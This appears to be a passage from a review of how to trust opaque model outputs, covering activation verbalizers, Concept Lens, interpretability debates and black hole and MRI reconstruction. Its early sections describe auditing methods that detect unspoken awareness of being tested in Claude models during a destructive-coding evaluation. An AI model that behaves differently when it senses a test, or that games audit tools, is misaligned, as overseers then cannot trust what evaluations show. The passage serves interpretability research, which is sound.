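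That edit contained the new rhyme, so it could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the target's instructions rewarded even numbers, although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adding the resulting vector made the target give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions captured the target's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may work like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. The original behaviour was also fragile and apparently did not recur through Anthropic's public interface.

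*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) includes such checks in a different method, Concept Lens, which looks for concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "black hole". A model completing a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should represent the concept "black hole" before it outputs "event horizon". An existing method that reads single tokens from an activation finds only "black".

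Concept Lens uses such tokens and the source text to generate candidate concepts. It then computes a vector for each candidate by running the model on a fixed prompt containing that candidate, and ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation. The candidates may be guesses from the text, but the ranking does not depend on the probability the language model assigned to each guess.

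Across five models and 2,400 sentences, the better of the method's two versions ranked the right concept in the top ten 54.5% of the time. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of the sentences, depending on the model and version. Most failures therefore occurred because the right concept was not among the candidates.

They also replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model, and its answers shifted towards those that fit the replacement. This shows that the vectors affect the model's later computation in the expected way. But as with the edited descriptions, an inserted vector could change the answer even if the model had not used the original concept. An auditor should therefore also test whether removing the original concept alone changes the answer.

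Šekrst and Geld recommend a similar check for natural language autoencoders. An auditor would edit a claim about what the activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim remains unverified. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and compare the model's behaviour with what the claim predicts. But Šekrst and Geld's objection to the reward experiment applies here too, because the added vector may carry the content of the edit.

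### Are the descriptions useful without a guarantee?

The strongest argument for the method is that it suggests hypotheses auditors can test by other means. The faulty translations, for example, were in the training data whether or not the description of the activation was accurate. A verbalizer also needs no question, so it can raise a possibility nobody thought to ask about, and the wording of a question cannot influence its output.

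The compute required limits this use, because the verbalizers for the Claude models generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Torrielli and colleagues showed that auditors can avoid much of this computation by describing only the 5% of positions that look most promising from the layout of the conversation. On three of their four datasets, this achieved at least 95.8% of the success rate of describing every position. Success required at least one description to mention the threat, but did not require confirming that the description was true.

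Checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested is harder, because nobody can observe this directly. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated this awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the figure was 26%, compared with under 1% for ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description indicated awareness. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of 0.35% per description would produce the 16%, so these figures are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model is aware.

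Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised it, and subtracting the vector lowered it. These results show that the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld note that this could be the benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. The verbalizer might also recognise a benchmark question from the text it recovers, even if the target model did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation.

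The secret-word design could help settle this. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to treat a harmless phrase as the sign of a test and another to treat it as ordinary, then give both copies the same transcript and use the same verbalizer to describe their activations. If only the descriptions of the first copy's activations mentioned a test, the verbalizer would have read that difference from the activations. The researchers would still have to remove the difference to find out whether it affects the model's behaviour.

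## When is trust in an opaque reconstruction justified?

A radiologist who receives a reconstructed scan cannot check the millions of arithmetic steps that produced it. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) define a process as opaque when a person cannot access and survey every step of the justification for its result. Saliency maps, null inputs and edited inputs reveal parts of a network's behaviour, but they don't let anyone survey its whole computation. Philosophers disagree about what would entitle the radiologist to believe the scan anyway.

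### The case for models that people can understand

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards. The advantage is easy to see in the serial number example. Suppose an engineer replaces the network with a formula:

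estimate = 100 + 0.1 × (reading − 100) + 16 × (1 for instrument 7, 0 for any other)

For a reading of 120 from instrument 7, the formula gives 118. A reader who knows what a serial number is can see the fault and delete the last term. Finding the same fault in a network requires either suspecting the serial numbers or testing the network on new data in which they are not linked to the target.

Rudin also argues that explanations added after training can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that reproduced the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The simple model showed racial bias. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) recounts Rudin's objection that this shows only that COMPAS might work this way.

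Doboszewski and Elder also list three faults that the philosopher Watson finds in current explanation methods. It is often unclear what the explanation is meant to describe, researchers rarely test explanations severely, and they treat an explanation as a finished product instead of an exchange between people. The first fault explains part of the dispute over suppressor variables, where a high score can be correct about the model but wrong about the location of the signal. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that computing an interpretable and faithful explanation is intractable for most non-trivial models. Saliency maps are also unreliable guides to unsuspected cues.

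Rudin denies that black boxes are more accurate in general, although this is a common defense of them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative. Its example of a high-stakes use is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's proprietary model.

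How much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable reconstruction method depends on the patient. Total variation is interpretable because its regulariser is a short, readable formula. In the experiment by Bhadra and colleagues, the U-Net did clearly better than total variation on adult brains, which resembled its training data, but hardly better on children's brains. A hospital that insisted on total variation would therefore have lost accuracy mainly on patients who resembled the U-Net's training data.

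Rudin's case is strongest when a model has a few inputs with clear meanings. Nobody could find a compression trace by reading a formula with a weight for each of a million pixels, even though the whole formula is written down. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, value interpretability because it lets scientists check that a model uses meaningful patterns instead of artefacts. But they write that a precise account of a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that reliability is often a better goal.

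### Trust in a reliable process

People can rely on an instrument without understanding it if it has worked well in the past. Durán and Formanek develop this idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a computed result if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. One good cup from a bad machine is luck and promises nothing about the next. Goldman's version does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement, and they name four sources of evidence for it:

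- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether sufficiently different models give the same result.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the techniques involved.
- Expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the judgement of whether a result is plausible.

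They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure how much stronger. The ranking can also change, as in climate science, where researchers have to rely more on experts because data are scarce.

Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, so their sources of reliability need some adjustment for a trained network. Verification covers less because nobody has written down the function the network is supposed to compute. Expert judgement of the output is even weaker, since false detail can look plausible.

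A network can be right most of the time and still be wrong about every patient who needs treatment. This happens if 5% of patients have a lesion and the network always draws healthy tissue, which is correct for the other 95%. A claim of reliability therefore has to state the kind of case it covers.

Durán and Formanek also acknowledge that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends, since the evidence for reliability must itself come from a reliable source. For example, nobody should trust a simulation whose random starting conditions come from a faulty random number generator, however well the rest of it works.

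### Evidence that links the model to its target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that opacity is usually the wrong thing to worry about. Her main case is deep neural networks, but she introduces her argument with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling designed using two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. Each coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule lets coins stay in mixed neighbourhoods.

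Anyone can follow every step of this model, and it showed how segregation could arise. But when Schelling introduced it, nobody had evidence that such preferences drive segregation in real cities. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence for the connection between a model and its target *link uncertainty*. Later studies reduced it somewhat by finding limited evidence that individual preferences do play a part.

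Sullivan asks when a model helps us understand a phenomenon, whereas a radiologist wants to know whether an image is correct. Sullivan's idea still applies, because the radiologist needs evidence that the input features behind the image depend on the patient's tissue. Transparency does not guarantee this dependence, since a model that returns a technician's sample number is fully transparent but has no proper link to its target.

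Evidence for a link can come from outside the model's track record. The physics of MRI connects the recorded frequencies to tissue before a network has reconstructed any images. No comparable theory exists for brain decoders, so researchers have to establish the link by experiment.

An auditor who wants to check the link still needs to know which features the model uses. Sullivan accepts this in a later restatement, where the high-level features that the model relies on matter but the inner details do not. This requirement is weaker than Rudin's, and a counterfactual test can partly meet it. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that higher stakes require both stronger external validation and more transparency. She and Rudin therefore disagree less about medical scans than they first appear to.

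### Using an opaque output as a lead

A scientist can also use an output without believing it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an old philosophical distinction between arriving at an idea and justifying it. Opacity matters when justifying an idea, but often not when arriving at one.

In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from geometric ones. It was correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and its gradients singled out three geometric quantities. The mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof does not depend on the network, so if the network had relied on a quirk of the dataset, the mathematicians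 would at worst have wasted their search.

The other case concerns where aftershocks follow an earthquake. Researchers measured forecasts by the probability that a place with an aftershock gets a higher score than a place without one. The best existing theory achieved 0.583 and a network 0.85. They then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by its agreement with physics and its own forecasts. That justification is less separate from the network than in the knot case, because the researchers picked the quantities for their match with the network's predictions. If the earthquake data skewed those predictions, they could also have skewed the choice of quantities, so the improved theory needs testing on other earthquakes.

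Duede is stricter than the reliabilists about outputs that people treat as findings. He thinks accuracy on test data gives some support, but usually less than a scientific discipline requires. He also thinks nobody has yet established an account of reliability that goes beyond test accuracy without examining how the network works internally.

A doctor could apply this advice by ordering a complete scan when a fast one shows a suspicious spot. But if the network has erased a lesion, the doctor has nothing to follow up. And if every fast scan needed a complete scan to confirm it, there would be no point in doing the fast one.

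### Imaging a black hole

Doboszewski and Elder test these ideas on the Event Horizon Telescope, radio telescopes around the world that together act as one nearly the size of the Earth. Each pair of telescopes samples the image at one spatial frequency at a time. The samples are so sparse that very different images fit them.

To produce the first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, published in 2019, astronomers ran three imaging methods with many settings. They trusted the ring in the image because it appeared across methods and settings, but they treated the bright spots on the ring as artefacts because the spots moved from one method to another.

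Machine learning is attractive because the analysis is slow. Data from 2018 led to a published image only in 2024. The telescopes currently observe for about a week a year, and a planned expansion would raise this to about three months. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for using an opaque method:

1. The training data are large and diverse enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
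2. Researchers track the bias that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers benchmark the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
4. The results agree with those of independent methods or lines of evidence.

The first two conditions always apply. Together with the third, they justify trust in familiar cases, such as watching a known black hole for changes at a known resolution. In unfamiliar cases, the method must also meet the fourth. When the conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand that the method be interpretable.

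Doboszewski and Elder's model case is a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, an automated system learned from these, and the system then reported 2,487 new trails in the full archive. Scientists checked the reports and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the system's opacity raises no concern about its reliability. But only 68% of its new trails passed the check, so the reliable process was the system together with the scientists. The scientists' check also could not find trails that the system had missed.

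### How PRIMO measures up

PRIMO is a method that other astronomers used to make a sharper image of M87's black hole from the same 2017 data. It is not a neural network, but it raises the same questions because it learns its prior from examples. The examples are 30 × 1,024, or 30,720, snapshots from simulations of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. PRIMO works in three steps:

1. It computes the principal components of the snapshots, a set of basic images whose weighted sums can reproduce them.
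2. It searches for the weighted sum that best matches the recorded frequencies.
3. It uses that sum to fill in the frequencies that the telescopes did not record.

The two-pixel example shows what the prior contributes. Suppose the only component is (3, 1) and the recorded sum is 4. Its weight must be 1, so the image is (3, 1). If the method also allows a second component, (1, −3), then (3, 1) and (0.5, 3.5) both fit the sum. With fewer components, the same data give a more definite answer, but the answer depends more on the choice of components.

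#### Diverse training data

The 30,720 snapshots all come from the same kind of simulation, so their number is little evidence of diversity. The simulations vary in gas temperature, density and pattern of inflow, however. PRIMO's developers also checked some choices they had kept fixed. When they trained it on black holes with one spin rate, it could still reconstruct simulated images of black holes with other rates.

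The most informative test used components from random, compact blobs that contained no black hole physics. PRIMO still produced accurate images, but it needed more components. This suggests that the data determine much of the result and that the simulations mainly make the search more efficient. The test would support a particular fine detail only if that detail also appeared in the images made with the different training set.

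#### Tracking bias

The simulations may bias PRIMO's reconstructions, and how much depends on the target. For M87, a clear class of simulations reproduces what astronomers observe. For Sagittarius A*, no simulation matched all eleven observed properties that astronomers checked. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one comparison when the researchers ran it for longer. They cannot tell whether the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements is at fault. PRIMO's training data may therefore be adequate for M87 but misleading for Sagittarius A*.

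#### Explored domains

Other methods had already produced images at the telescope's normal resolution. PRIMO's image is about twice as sharp because PRIMO learned from simulations how fine structure relates to coarse structure. In the null space, which the data do not constrain, such detail comes from the prior. PRIMO's developers state a limit beyond which they consider the detail unreliable, and they published a version blurred to the telescope's resolution.

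Doboszewski and Elder accept the blurred version but advise against drawing conclusions from the extra detail, because no independent method can check it. That advice is sound for now, but the detail may still be correct. A higher-resolution array could confirm or refute it, and until then researchers can treat it as a prediction, much as Duede recommends.

#### Independent methods

The fourth condition is the hardest for PRIMO to meet. Its developers scaled the training images using a mass of 6.5 billion suns. That value came from the motions of stars and the 2019 analysis of the same telescope data, while measurements of gas had given a different mass. Any similarity in size between PRIMO's ring and the 2019 ring is partly because the earlier result helped set the size of the training images.

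PRIMO also bears on the dispute about transparency. Wetzel and colleagues rate its central technique, principal component analysis, 5 out of 5 for interpretability and neural networks 1 out of 5. The doubts about PRIMO concern its training data, so even a clear understanding of the algorithm does not remove them. But its simple design makes those doubts easy to state and test, as the experiment with random blobs shows.

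### Can a good record hide a spurious cue?

The strongest argument against reliabilism is that a model can pass every benchmark by following a cue that all the benchmarks share. Doboszewski and Elder describe a case from cosmology that comes close to this. Researchers used 2,000 simulated universes with about a million galaxies to train models that infer the density of matter in the universe from a single galaxy. The models could get within about 10% of the right value, but those trained on one suite of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa.

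Doboszewski and Elder count this as a failure of the first condition. The training data were large and contained many different universes, but the rules for simulating galaxies hardly varied within a suite. Held-out galaxies from the same suite followed the same rules, so testing on more of them could not have revealed the problem. It is hard to say whether the models relied on artefacts of one suite or on real differences between the two suites, partly because the networks are opaque.

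The reliabilist can correctly reply that the second suite exposed the failure without anyone having to look inside the networks. But this depends on having a benchmark that does not share the cue.

Suppose a network is equally likely to rely on tissue or on a cue. A network that relies on tissue passes a hospital's benchmark 90% of the time. A network that relies on the cue also passes 90% of the time if the hospital's data contain the usual link between cue and target, but only 10% of the time if they don't. If every hospital's data contain the link, both kinds of network pass equally often, so even a thousand passes provide no evidence about which one the network relies on.

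Now suppose that each new hospital has a 50% chance of breaking the link. The network that relies on the cue then passes half the time, so one pass favours tissue by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the hospitals break the link independently, ten passes favour it by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. But if the cue comes from scanner software that all ten share, the link holds either in all of them or in none. Ten passes then favour tissue by a factor of only 2, and testing more hospitals with that software cannot raise it.

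So the record of ten passes could be strong evidence or almost none, and the auditor can't tell which without knowing how the hospitals produced their data. This is the kind of evidence Sullivan asks for. Reliabilism survives the objection only if its defenders count this knowledge as part of the case for reliability. Understanding the model also helps, because an auditor who knows that a network responds to faint noise patterns will look for hospitals with different scanners, not just hospitals in different cities.

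This suggests a compromise between Rudin and the reliabilists. Requiring an interpretable model has little benefit when independent checks are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, as in the search for asteroids. It has more benefit when mistakes harm people and all the available data may come from the same source.

### When are two methods independent?

Agreement between methods is evidence only if they would probably disagree when the result was wrong. Methods can fail this requirement in several ways.

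Two reconstruction methods that share a prior can agree closely even when that prior is wrong, so their agreement doesn't test it. Close agreement between methods with different priors is good evidence that the data determined the answer. In the one-number example, raising the prior mean by 10 moved the estimate by 9 with the poor instrument but only by 1 with the precise one, so two methods whose priors differed by that much would agree closely only with the precise instrument.

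Reconstruction methods that agree may share the same faulty data. All three methods behind the 2019 image of the M87 black hole used the same recordings. Their agreement helps rule out errors due to one algorithm's assumptions, but if a fault in the recordings had imitated a ring, all three could have shown it. Only a new observation can rule out such a fault, so the later image from the 2018 data is a different kind of check. Similarly, an auditor who compares two MRI networks on one patient's scan can't rule out a fault in the scan data.

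The methods may share training or design. Two of the three belong to the same family, regularised maximum likelihood, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods. Doboszewski and Elder write that the telescope's imaging does not rely on the gas simulations, but also that the training data for these two methods included a full library of them. If so, the two methods have more in common with PRIMO than the contrast between them suggests. The training data also included simple shapes such as disks and double blobs, which reduces the risk that the methods would turn everything into a ring.

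The same caution applies to robustness analysis in general. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic simulations, one that follows individual people and one that follows travel between regions. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak and differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a reason to believe the timing. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have shifted both peaks together.

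An auditor can measure some of this dependence. If two networks receive another person's scan and still agree on a detail of the original patient, that detail probably comes from a shared prior. Data from a known object provide another check. If two imaging methods both produced a ring when the simulated source was a disk, their agreement on a ring in the real data would be very weak evidence that the ring exists.

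### Which tests support which condition?

| Test | Condition it mainly supports | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Tracking bias | It suggests inputs, such as a label or a distant patch, that the auditor should check for a cue |
| Null-input control | Benchmarking | It shows how much of the benchmark score the model achieves without information about the target |
| Bottleneck test | Benchmarking | It shows how little input is enough for a good score, and so how demanding the benchmark is |
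| Counterfactual test | Diverse training data and tracking bias | It shows whether the model responds correctly to combinations that the training data lacked, and which cue it follows |

None of these tests establishes the fourth condition, agreement, because each examines a single model and agreement requires a second method or measurement. In medicine, the most direct second measurement is a complete scan, given to a random sample of the patients who receive a fast one. Random selection allows the sample to include patients whose reconstructions look normal, so the complete scans could reveal lesions that the network erased.
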